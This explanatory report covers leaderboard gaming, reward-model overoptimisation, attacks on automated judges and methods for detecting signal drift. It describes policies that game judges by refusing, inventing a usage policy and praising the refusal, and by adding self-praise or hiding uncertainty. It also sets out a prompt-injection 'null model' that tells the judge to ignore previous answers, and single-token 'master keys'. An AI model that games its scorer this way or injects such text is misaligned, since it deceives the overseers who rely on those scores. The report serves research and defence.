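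| Variants tested | Identical variants: gain at first | Identical variants: lasting gain | Different variants: gain at first | Different variants: lasting gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 0 | 22 | 11 |
| 27 | 20 | 0 | 28 | 14 |

The two sides disagree about the size of the effect on the real site. Singh and colleagues report their simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. An 11-point advantage can still move a model up a few places in the ranking when scores are close.

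Arena also argued that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best version is good. This is right if "better" means more popular with the site's voters. Singh and colleagues tested two versions of a larger Cohere model, both of which had done well on internal measures. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The margins of error overlapped here too, but if the gap was real, choosing the higher scorer would mainly have selected for the voters' taste.

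The public also didn't always get the version that voters had seen. When Meta's Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, rose to second place on the leaderboard in April 2025, users were confused because they didn't find it that good. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this may have been because Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". The Decoder reports similar doubts from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI engineer, who found that a Gemini model far ahead on the leaderboard did worse when he used it himself. His experience is only an anecdote, but it's the kind of mismatch to expect when companies tune models to win votes.

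Singh and colleagues call private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies, and they found no private tests by academic labs. Arena replied that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. Both may be partly right, since some developers may not have known that private testing was open to everyone.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended that Arena publish every score and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena instead planned to add a label when a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel before release. The label would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. A company that tested exactly 10 would avoid the label, and according to the table, testing 10 is enough to gain 15 points by luck alone.

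A company can also train its models on what visitors ask during private tests. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data. They put the share that went to open models at about 9%, while Arena puts it at 41%, mostly because the 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 30% for models that publish only their trained parameters brings the total to 39%.

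Singh and colleagues tested how much such data could help by raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an automated judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show how far the model would have risen on the leaderboard. The extra data brought only limited benefits on other tasks, which suggests that the model had mostly improved at Arena-style questions.

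## How reward models and automated judges are exploited

Reward models and automated judges stand in for raters during training, which adds a second source of error. Even careful, honest raters can make only a limited number of comparisons, so a model that learns from those comparisons will overrate some kinds of answer, and training will then make those answers more common.

### From comparisons to a reward

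Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which Chatbot Arena uses to rank whole models, but apply it to individual answers. It starts by giving each answer a positive strength and assuming that an answer wins in proportion to its share of the total:

P(A beats B) = strength(A) / (strength(A) + strength(B))

If each strength is written as e^r, where r is the answer's reward, dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) gives:

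P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability that answer A beats answer B is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B), the difference between their rewards. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer with a 1-point lead wins 73% of comparisons, and one with a 3-point lead wins 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it.

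The reward model is usually a language model adapted to output a single number, r, for a question and answer. Developers adjust it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, by reducing this quantity for each comparison:

loss = −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores it 1 point below, the loss is 1.31. The training data record which answer raters chose but not why, so the model can reduce its loss by rewarding any feature that is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones, whether or not the raters cared about it.

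### The penalty for moving away

Developers then train the language model, which researchers call the policy, to maximise:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy's answers have moved from what the starting model would have written. To estimate it, a developer samples answers from the policy, calculates how many times more probable each is under the policy than under the starting model, and averages the natural logs of those ratios. If every sampled answer is ten times as probable under the policy, the estimate is the natural log of 10, or about 2.3. If the two models are identical, the divergence is zero.

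The penalty exists because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on. The setting β controls how much reward the policy must gain to justify a given move away from the original model. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

A small bias in the reward can therefore become a large one in the policy. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The reward model can fit this by giving the longer answer an extra log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. If the two answers start out equally probable and β is 1, the policy will favour the longer one 60% to 40%, just as the raters did. If β is 0.1, it will favour the longer one 98% to 2%.

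### Measuring overoptimisation

To see when training against a reward model stops helping, researchers need to know the true quality of the answers at every stage, which would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI instead used a separate reward model in place of human raters.

This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one, and trained smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised answers against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. As they did so, they tracked the gold score, which counted as the true reward.

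The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that these curves fit the gold score well:

- best-of-n sampling: d(a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b × log d)

The constant a reflects how fast the true reward rises at first, and b reflects how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Both depend on the method and on the size of the proxy and its training data. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then found that it also fit results for up to 60,000.

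Best-of-n sampling changes which answers come out without changing the language model. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
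| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

True reward peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers, and returns to zero at d = 4, which corresponds to about 24 million. Sampling 16 answers gives 90% of the possible gain. In this example, a developer who samples 1,000 answers instead of 147 loses little of that gain, and nobody is likely to sample 24 million answers to one question.

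Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. With the same constants, its curve would peak at a d of about 20. But it also needs far more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, so the later peak doesn't make it safer. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared the two methods at equal proxy scores rather than at equal d, the results looked similar.

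Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher true rewards, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty was no better than stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

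Because a model supplied the labels, the experiment leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what they would want if they fully understood the answers. That gap was large in the earlier experiments on misled raters. A developer could therefore train a policy that misleads people even with a reward model that predicts its raters perfectly.

### What later work confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, even though these have no separate reward model. The paper's gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

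The 2022 work found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the highest achievable true reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They model the rewards of possible answers as random draws from a bell curve. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so even a perfect learner can only pick the best of those. In the simplest version of their model, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the upper limit from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations above average.

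The same theory suggests that the KL divergence at which a developer stops optimising should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With ten times as much data, a developer can go about 2.3 nats further, which for best-of-n sampling means about ten times as many samples.

To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward for the smallest proxy. A formula based on the plain logarithm of the number of comparisons explained almost as much, at 99.0%, but one based on the square root explained only 80.3%. The results clearly show that extra data brings rapidly diminishing returns, but the exact form is less certain. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels. Such noise is milder than deliberate label flipping, because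 it mostly affects close calls and doesn't favour any particular answer. The tests used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting method that imitates reinforcement learning, without training a policy or collecting human preferences.

Other recent work studies rubrics, lists of criteria written for each question. An automated judge marks each criterion, and the weighted share that an answer satisfies becomes its reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded policies every 20 training steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another model family. The stronger judge's scores rose and then fell, while the training judge's kept improving. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the stronger judge's scores ended 22 points below their peak. The paper argues that a constant bias in a judge would shift its scores up or down but wouldn't make them rise and then fall.

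### When the gold standard is fooled too

All these experiments rely on the gold model being harder to fool than the proxy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a case where it wasn't. They used scores from a gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, to train two kinds of smaller judge. One kind gave a score immediately, and the other reasoned in writing first. After training, the two kinds agreed with the gold judge to a similar extent on a fixed set of answers.

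Policies trained with judges that didn't reason followed the familiar pattern of a rising proxy score and a falling gold score. Policies trained with reasoning judges earned very high gold scores. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that these policies had earned these scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and then adding an assessment that declared the refusal appropriate.

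The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which neither the policy nor the smaller judges had trained with. An 8-billion-parameter policy based on Llama 3.1 beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time on the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a test with an automated judge. That placed it above much stronger models, including Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini.

This result supports Gao, Schulman and Hilton's warning about policies that manipulate their scorer, because the gold score didn't reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues had even added a rule to the judges' prompt to guard against outputs designed to win high scores. They trained without a KL penalty because they had found that it didn't improve performance.

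Self-praise can also raise scores when a judge grades with a rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) rescored responses after telling the judge not to give credit for mere claims of correctness, and the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 out of 1. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier case in which models fooled the judge by adding wordy self-evaluations. A shoe review can earn credit for "independently tested" by containing those words, unless the judge looks for a description of the test.

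### What reward models overvalue

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise, much as a web page's score can be described as quality plus gaming plus noise. The best-documented biases concern length, formatting, agreement with the user and a confident tone, most of which start out as reasonable clues to quality.

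**Length.** Longer answers are often more complete, and they win more often in preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that length is a dominant style factor in large-scale human voting.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. It compared wrong answers averaging 184 words with concise correct answers averaging 171 words and padded correct answers averaging 477. An older reward model could hardly distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually scored padded correct answers higher than wrong ones, apparently because it rewarded the padding.

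Several newer reward models instead penalised length, after their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for longer answers. Padding a correct answer could make it lose to a shorter wrong one. A model that penalises length can still be gamed by leaving out necessary detail.

**Formatting.** Headings and bold text make an answer easier to scan, which helps a hurried rater and probably wins comparisons between answers with similar content. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tracks this kind of bias by counting paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks (as in "Sure!"). It also measures how much of the question's wording an answer repeats. All of these features are easy to add. Fein and colleagues found a subtler bias, in which reward models favour or penalise answers that resemble the style of particular language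 models.

If enough raters prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model can learn to favor agreement. A user who believes that expensive shoes prevent injuries, for example, may prefer an answer that says they do. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reproduced this process by adding a flattering phrase to part of a preference dataset, making the phrase a strong but unreliable sign of the better answer. A standard reward model trained on the altered data generally did worse than alternatives designed to resist such shortcuts, even on answers without the phrase.

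**Confident tone.** Raters who can't check an answer may take hesitation as a sign of ignorance. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models by adding a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers. The models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average. All five also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it expressed doubt, so a policy trained with them would learn to hide its uncertainty when users most need to know about it.

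Some of the four biases are easier to remove than others. Fein and colleagues reduced the effects of length and hedging with a simple adjustment inside the reward model, but it did little to reduce agreement or sensitivity to model style. One bias can also replace another. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that penalising length may instead train models to agree more and sound more confident, which also raises the score.

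### A model that ignores the question

An automated judge receives the answer as part of its prompt, so the answer can include text meant to change how the judge interprets its task. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated an extreme case with a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question.

They first tried persuasive text, such as a claim that the response met every criterion. But these null models won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a late-2023 version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from GPT-4.

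A different text won 76.8% of the time. It imitated the layout of the judge's prompt and contained an instruction to ignore the previous answers, followed by a fake comparison between two empty answers to an instruction to output nothing. The judge treated this comparison as the real one. Since the two empty answers were identical, it tended to pick the first, and the researchers had labelled them so that this choice counted as a win. They also designed the text to win when the benchmark showed the real answers in the opposite order.

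The researchers then added an opening string, which they found by random search on public instructions rather than the benchmark's own. This raised the win rate to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time. The null model also slightly beat the best verified results on two other benchmarks, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench.

AlpacaEval's length correction, which is meant to stop long answers from winning unfairly, made the cheating more effective. The null model gave a short, useless answer, and the correction raised its win rate by almost 10 percentage points, from 76.9%.

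### One token to fool a judge

The null model was a deliberate attack on judges that are now old. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, describes a simpler failure they found by accident while training a model on questions with known answers. A judge compared each response with the correct answer and replied yes or no. The run collapsed, with the model's responses shrinking to fewer than 30 tokens. They were often just an opening such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", but the judge kept marking them correct.

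Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such "master keys" on a range of judges, using each key as the entire response. The keys included a colon, a full stop and a blank space. The table shows how often judges accepted them across five sets of questions, and how accurate each judge was on VerifyBench, a test of ordinary marking.

| Judge | Keys accepted, average | Keys accepted, worst case | Accuracy on ordinary marking |
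|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of resistance to these keys. Qwen2.5-72B was as accurate as GPT-4o but accepted the keys more than four times as often. For training, the worst case matters more than the average, because a policy that finds one successful key can use it for every question. Claude Sonnet 4 did worst when judging blank responses to high-school maths problems.

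The review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) attributes the failure to judges solving the question themselves instead of assessing the response. A judge that works out the right answer and matches it to the reference may then reply yes even if the response is empty. One of Zhao and colleagues' tests partly supports this. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate on primary-school maths fell from 87.6% to zero. But on general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so there must be other causes too.

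### Whether current judges still fail

Open models still had this weakness in later tests. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) searched for new keys automatically, using the judges' own predictions of how a solution might begin. The search produced ordinary-looking strings of up to seven tokens, which a policy could plausibly write by chance. The paper tested six general-purpose judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on four datasets. In 22 of the 24 combinations, at least one string got a wrong answer accepted for more than 90% of the questions.

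That figure overstates the everyday risk, because it assumes the attacker can try hundreds of strings on each question. A typical single string worked about 30% of the time. The strings also replaced the whole response. When Li and colleagues added them to the end of a wrong solution instead, the success rate was at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges and 27.5% for a small Llama judge. But some single strings were very effective. The word "Okay" followed by a comma got Qwen3-30B to accept 50% to 87% of wrong responses, depending on the dataset.

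They also tested whether a policy would find such weaknesses by itself. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, training collapsed into false passes in five of ten runs on one set of maths problems and three of ten on another. After they trained the judge to reject the strings they had found, the policy's training never collapsed.

The evidence on commercial judges is older. The newest ones in these experiments, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025. Developers of later models have had time to train against the published master keys, so a blank answer may no longer fool them. The invented usage policies are a greater concern because they fooled judges not previously known to fail that way, and a fix for master keys wouldn't stop them.

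### How this differs from search spam

Search spammers have something to sell and work against the search engine to sell it. The null model is also adversarial, because someone designed it to beat a judge. In training, however, the developer runs both the judge and the algorithm that exploits it, and gains nothing from the exploit.

Training also makes far more attempts. Fudan University researchers published up to 40 posts per topic in their experiments on AI search. Liu and colleagues ran up to 1,200 training steps with a batch size of 1,024, so the judge scored at least 1.2 million responses in about five days. If one response in 100,000 contained an exploit, 40 attempts would have a 0.04% chance of including one, while 1.2 million would include about 12. The actual number would be higher, because each successful exploit makes the policy more likely to repeat it.

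A policy in training also gets better feedback than a web publisher does. It gets a score for every response, from a judge that usually stays the same throughout the run, while a publisher sees only where a page ranks, often days later and after competitors' changes have affected the result.

A model can exploit a judge without intending to, as happened with ChatGPT's goblins. Even the invented usage policies, which look like deliberate deception, could have started with a chance refusal that scored well. So a developer can't rely on purpose, as Google's spam policies often do, to tell honest high scores from exploits.

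Unlike a search engine, a developer can inspect every response and stop the run. This was easy when responses shrank to a few words, but harder with the invented policies, because the scores looked excellent and the problem became clear only when someone read the responses.

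## Detecting that a signal has drifted

A score can keep rising after it stops tracking quality, so you can't detect the problem from the score alone. Suppose a quality filter passes 20% of crawled pages in one month and 30% a few months later. The crawl may contain more of the kinds of page that usually pass, publishers may have improved their pages, or publishers may have learned what the filter rewards. The filter has become less reliable only in the last case. The table gives invented figures for each case.

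| What happened | Tutorials' share of the crawl | Tutorials that pass | Other pages that pass | All pages that pass | Passing pages that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| The crawl covers more tutorials | 50% | 50% | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| Publishers improve their pages | 25% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 80% |
| Publishers only add headings | 25% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 53% |

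Sorting the pages by type reveals the change in mix, because tutorials pass no more often than before. But only the last column separates better pages from gamed ones, and people or some other trusted source must judge quality to fill it in. The mix can affect that column too. If the filter is less reliable on shop pages, crawling more of them lowers the overall share of good pages, so comparing within each type is safer.

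Statisticians call a change in the mix of inputs "covariate drift" or "virtual drift." They call it "real concept drift" when the same inputs come to imply a different outcome. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) tested how much drift a monitor can detect without outcome data. The study introduced artificial changes into about 590,000 transactions from a public fraud dataset and withheld the fraud labels for 30 to 180 days. The label-free checks caught every change in the mix of transactions, but missed cases where the transactions looked the same as before and different ones were fraudulent. Such checks would also miss a spammer whose pages have ordinary-looking features.

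### Audit sets and fresh samples

An audit set is a fixed sample of items that trusted raters have scored. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning an automatic scorer on this set whenever the scorer's version or settings change, and at regular intervals, such as every quarter. The items and the human scores stay the same, so any change in the automatic scores must come from the scorer.

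Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, used this idea to tell whether the product had got worse or the judge had changed. In the simulations, a language model judged 30% of a stream of answers, and a product monitor raised an alarm if the scores fell. After every fifth item, the same judge also re-scored one of 200 human-rated answers, and a judge monitor checked whether the judge's scores had moved relative to the human ones. If the judge monitor raised an alarm first, or soon enough after the product monitor, the system attributed the change to the judge. If only the product monitor raised an alarm, the system attributed the change to the product.

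Li built the streams from scores that real models had given to real answers and summaries. Each stream had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised average scores on most criteria by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge monitor detected this change in all 60 runs on answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 items. With 50 audit items and a check after every 20th item, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on answers and 4 of 60 on summaries.

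Instructing the judge to be stricter lowered the scores, which could also set off the product monitor. When the system gave the judge monitor 300 extra items to catch up, it correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on answers and in all 120 on summaries. The product had also got worse in half of these runs, but the system reports only the judge when both monitors raise an alarm close together. A team would therefore have to check the product again after dealing with the judge.

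A frozen audit set can't detect gaming by publishers, because publishers can't change the pages in it. To catch it, trusted raters also have to score new pages, drawn at random from every score band, including pages the filter rejected. Mixing in some old audit pages shows whether the raters' own standards have changed.

| Filter's scores on old pages | Raters' scores on old pages | Gap between filter and raters on new pages | Likely explanation |
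|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | The mix or the quality of pages changed |
| Changed | Same | Changed | The filter changed |
| Same | Changed | Changed | The raters' standards changed |
| Same | Same | Changed | New pages mislead the filter, or more of them are of a type it judges badly |

Fresh ratings are expensive. If 80% of passing pages are good, a random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall to 53%. Reducing the margin to 2 points requires rating about 1,600 pages.

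### Tracking the gap over time

Developers can track the same gap during training by having a more trusted scorer grade the outputs at intervals, as in the overoptimisation experiments. Suppose both scores start at 5. At the next three checks the reward model gives 6, 7 and 8, and the trusted scorer gives 5.8, 6.0 and 5.5. The gap widens at every check, but the trusted score falls only at the last one. A widening gap is therefore a warning, and developers can use the trusted score to decide when to stop training.

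Averages can also hide drift, as they did in the CHASE simulation of repeated rewriting, so it helps to track the correlation between the two scores. The trusted scorer may itself be wrong, as when invented usage policies fooled a gold judge. Reading some of the highest-scoring outputs helps check both scorers.

Noticing a gap isn't always enough. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' doubts.

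Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run 20 times on independent data, has a 64% chance of raising at least one. Li repeated a rolling test at the 5% level after every audit item, which Li describes as the industry's default practice. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the answer streams where nothing had changed.

Li's own monitor avoids this by treating each check as a bet. It starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and, before each audit result, decides how much to stake on the judge having become harsher or more lenient. For a bet that the judge has become harsher, the result multiplies the money by:

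1 + stake × (usual gap − new gap)

Here the gap is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the money has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 units, however often anyone checks. Li ran ten sets of bets on the answers at once, covering five criteria in two directions, so raising the alarm at 100 units kept the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%. The observed false alarm rate was about 3%.

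### Comparing score distributions

When trusted scores are late or too expensive, operators can check whether the distribution of automatic scores has changed. Banks have the same problem with loans, because they may wait a year to find out who defaults. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe the measure that banks use most, the population stability index:

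PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The sum runs over score bands. The table applies it to a filter whose pages have moved towards the top band.

| Score band | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026) puts the upper threshold at 0.2. The value of 0.063 wouldn't raise an alarm by either standard. But if only the high band passes the filter, 50% more pages are now getting through.

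The rule of thumb also doesn't account for sample size. With three bands and a sample of 50 pages, the index would exceed 0.1 about 8% of the time by chance. With 10,000 pages, it would rarely exceed 0.001 by chance, so 0.063 would be overwhelming evidence of a change. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore proposes calculating a standard error for the index. It also warns that one small band can dominate the total. For example, a band that grew from 0.5% to 4% of pages would add 0.073 by itself.

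Ordinary significance tests have the opposite weakness: in large samples, they detect changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of a bank's customers who are male rises from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare distributions, gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the change is statistically significant. The stability index for the same change is only 0.0001.

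Neither method shows why a distribution moved. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a lender that enters the market and checks the credit records of every potential customer. Each check is recorded as a credit enquiry, so if a scorecard counts recent enquiries against applicants, their scores get worse even though their finances haven't changed. Similarly, if a popular publishing tool started adding summaries to every page, filter scores could rise without any change in what the pages say.

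In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested how well different detectors identify the type of change, mostly on artificial streams of 20,000 items with a change halfway through. A detector that used only the inputs detected a change in their mix after about 1,000 items, but it missed every case in which the inputs stayed the same and their link to the outcome changed. Detectors that tracked a model's error rate often raised an alarm when only the mix of inputs had changed.

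Oda's alternative trains two classifiers to predict whether an item is old or new. One uses only the item, while the other also uses its correct label. If the label improves the prediction, the relationship between items and labels has changed. For a quality filter, the label would be a trusted rater's verdict. When old and new items barely overlap, as they might if a crawl suddenly covered a new language, the method flags them as too different to compare.

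The method identified every change correctly, with no false alarms in 40 runs, although that many runs can't rule out an error rate of up to about 9%. It took 500 to 1,650 items to detect a change. When labels arrived 1,000 items late, it detected real concept drift 1,000 items later. Oda also tested *WATCH* (2025), a monitor designed to adapt to mild changes in the mix and raise an alarm at harmful ones. It reacted to sharp changes within about 50 items but missed three of five subtler ones. This was Oda's own version of the program, so the original might perform differently.

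Knowing what kind of drift occurred helps a developer decide whether to retrain. In one of Oda's experiments, retraining a model after a change in mix used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. After one kind of real concept drift, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%.

### Rewriting a page and revisiting it

A rewrite test measures how much a score depends on features that shouldn't affect it. An auditor rewrites a page in a different style without changing its meaning, then scores both versions. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote pages in Wikipedia's style and got some of them past FineWeb-Edu's filter. An overall average can hide large differences between subjects. Among pages about books and literature, nearly three quarters of the rewritten versions scored above the median for the originals.

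The test covers only the text that the scorer reads. The three classifiers in that experiment take at most 512 tokens at a time, so if a developer scores only the start of a long page, the rest can't affect the result. An auditor should also try changing or moving the later text.

Repeating the test on the same frozen pages can show whether a new version of a filter depends more on style than the old one. Results on fresh pages are harder to interpret. If rewriting raises scores less than it used to, the filter may have improved, or publishers may already be writing in the style it rewards. The rewriting model can also add or drop facts, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge, so someone has to check a sample of the rewrites.

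OpenAI's audit of the rewards behind ChatGPT's goblins was a similar check on a live system, although it didn't use controlled rewrites.

Archived crawls hold copies of the same page from different dates, so an auditor can score the old and new copies with the same version of a filter. This rules out a change in the filter as the cause of any difference in scores. Suppose the average score in a crawl rises from 2.0 to 2.3. If the pages present in both crawls still average 2.0, the rise comes from pages that entered or left the crawl. If those pages' scores also rose, raters can compare the old and new copies of the pages that gained most and judge whether they improved.

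Comparing successive crawls misses pages that are new or were gamed from the start. It also misses cloaking if the crawler never receives the page that visitors see. Using this method to find pages written to pass training filters seems to be only a proposal, but researchers have made related comparisons on live systems. Carlini and colleagues checked for altered images, and Bevendorff and colleagues repeated product searches for a year.

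### Checking raters and voters

Methods that use trusted ratings depend on the raters. A common check is to hide test items with known answers among their normal work. Suppose each rater gets ten test items with two possible answers and must get at least nine right. Someone who guesses passes about 1% of the time, but a rater who is right 90% of the time fails about 26% of the time. More test items would separate the two better. This check can't catch raters who recognise the test items or get the right answers from a chatbot.

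When nobody knows the right answers, an operator can estimate each rater's reliability from how the raters agree. The best-known method is the Dawid–Skene model, which two statisticians published in 1979. It works in four steps:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, such as approving a bad page.
3. Recalculate the probable truth for each item, giving more weight to reliable raters.
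4. Repeat the previous two steps until the estimates settle.

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, whether a page is good or bad. The reliable rater calls a page good, and the others call it bad. If half of all pages are good, the odds that this one is good are:

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4

The page therefore has an 80% chance of being good, although most raters called it bad. Running the model on each month's ratings could show whether a rater is getting worse.

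The basic model assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If two of them consult the same chatbot, their agreement makes both look more reliable than they are. Honest raters can share mistakes too, as the raters in Wen and colleagues' programming pilot apparently did. A model based on agreement can't correct an error that nearly everyone makes, so it needs some items with independently verified answers.

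On public voting sites, one person may also control many accounts. An operator can look for accounts that vote alike more often than chance would explain, share network addresses, or are active in the same bursts. Even a long run of identical votes doesn't prove that one person controls two accounts, because a large site has so many pairs that some will match by chance. If independent voters agree on 60% of comparisons, the chance that two of them agree on 30 in a row is about 1 in 4.5 million. But 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so if all the voters were independent and every pair had 30 comparisons in common, about 11 pairs would match perfectly.

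Loyal fans of one model may vote alike without coordinating, and an attacker can add random votes to make coordinated accounts look different from each other. On Chatbot Arena, visitors write their own questions, so two accounts rarely judge the same pair of answers. Its operators knew of no manipulation in January 2025, but that doesn't show how many attempts their defences would catch.

### Looking for something rare

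The same problem of chance matches affects any search for planted pages. Suppose 0.13% of pages are planted, borrowing the share of attempted comments that Graf and colleagues estimated would reach a training corpus. The true share of planted pages is unknown. A detector catches 95% of planted pages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 pages, it would produce:

| | Pages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
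| Planted | 130 | 124 |
| Not planted | 99,870 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,123 |

Only about 11% of the flagged pages are planted, so deleting them all would remove about eight pages that weren't planted for each one that was. That may be acceptable to a corpus builder, since the deletions amount to just 1.1% of the corpus, but a flag would be a poor basis for accusing a publisher.

The number of flagged pages is also a weak sign of drift. If the share of planted pages doubled to 0.26%, the detector would flag 1.24% of all pages instead of 1.12%. A small change in the false positive rate could offset that increase or produce a similar one.

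A second check on the flagged pages helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 117 planted pages and 10 others flagged, so 92% of the remaining flags would be right. If the same harmless features trigger both detectors, the second check helps much less.

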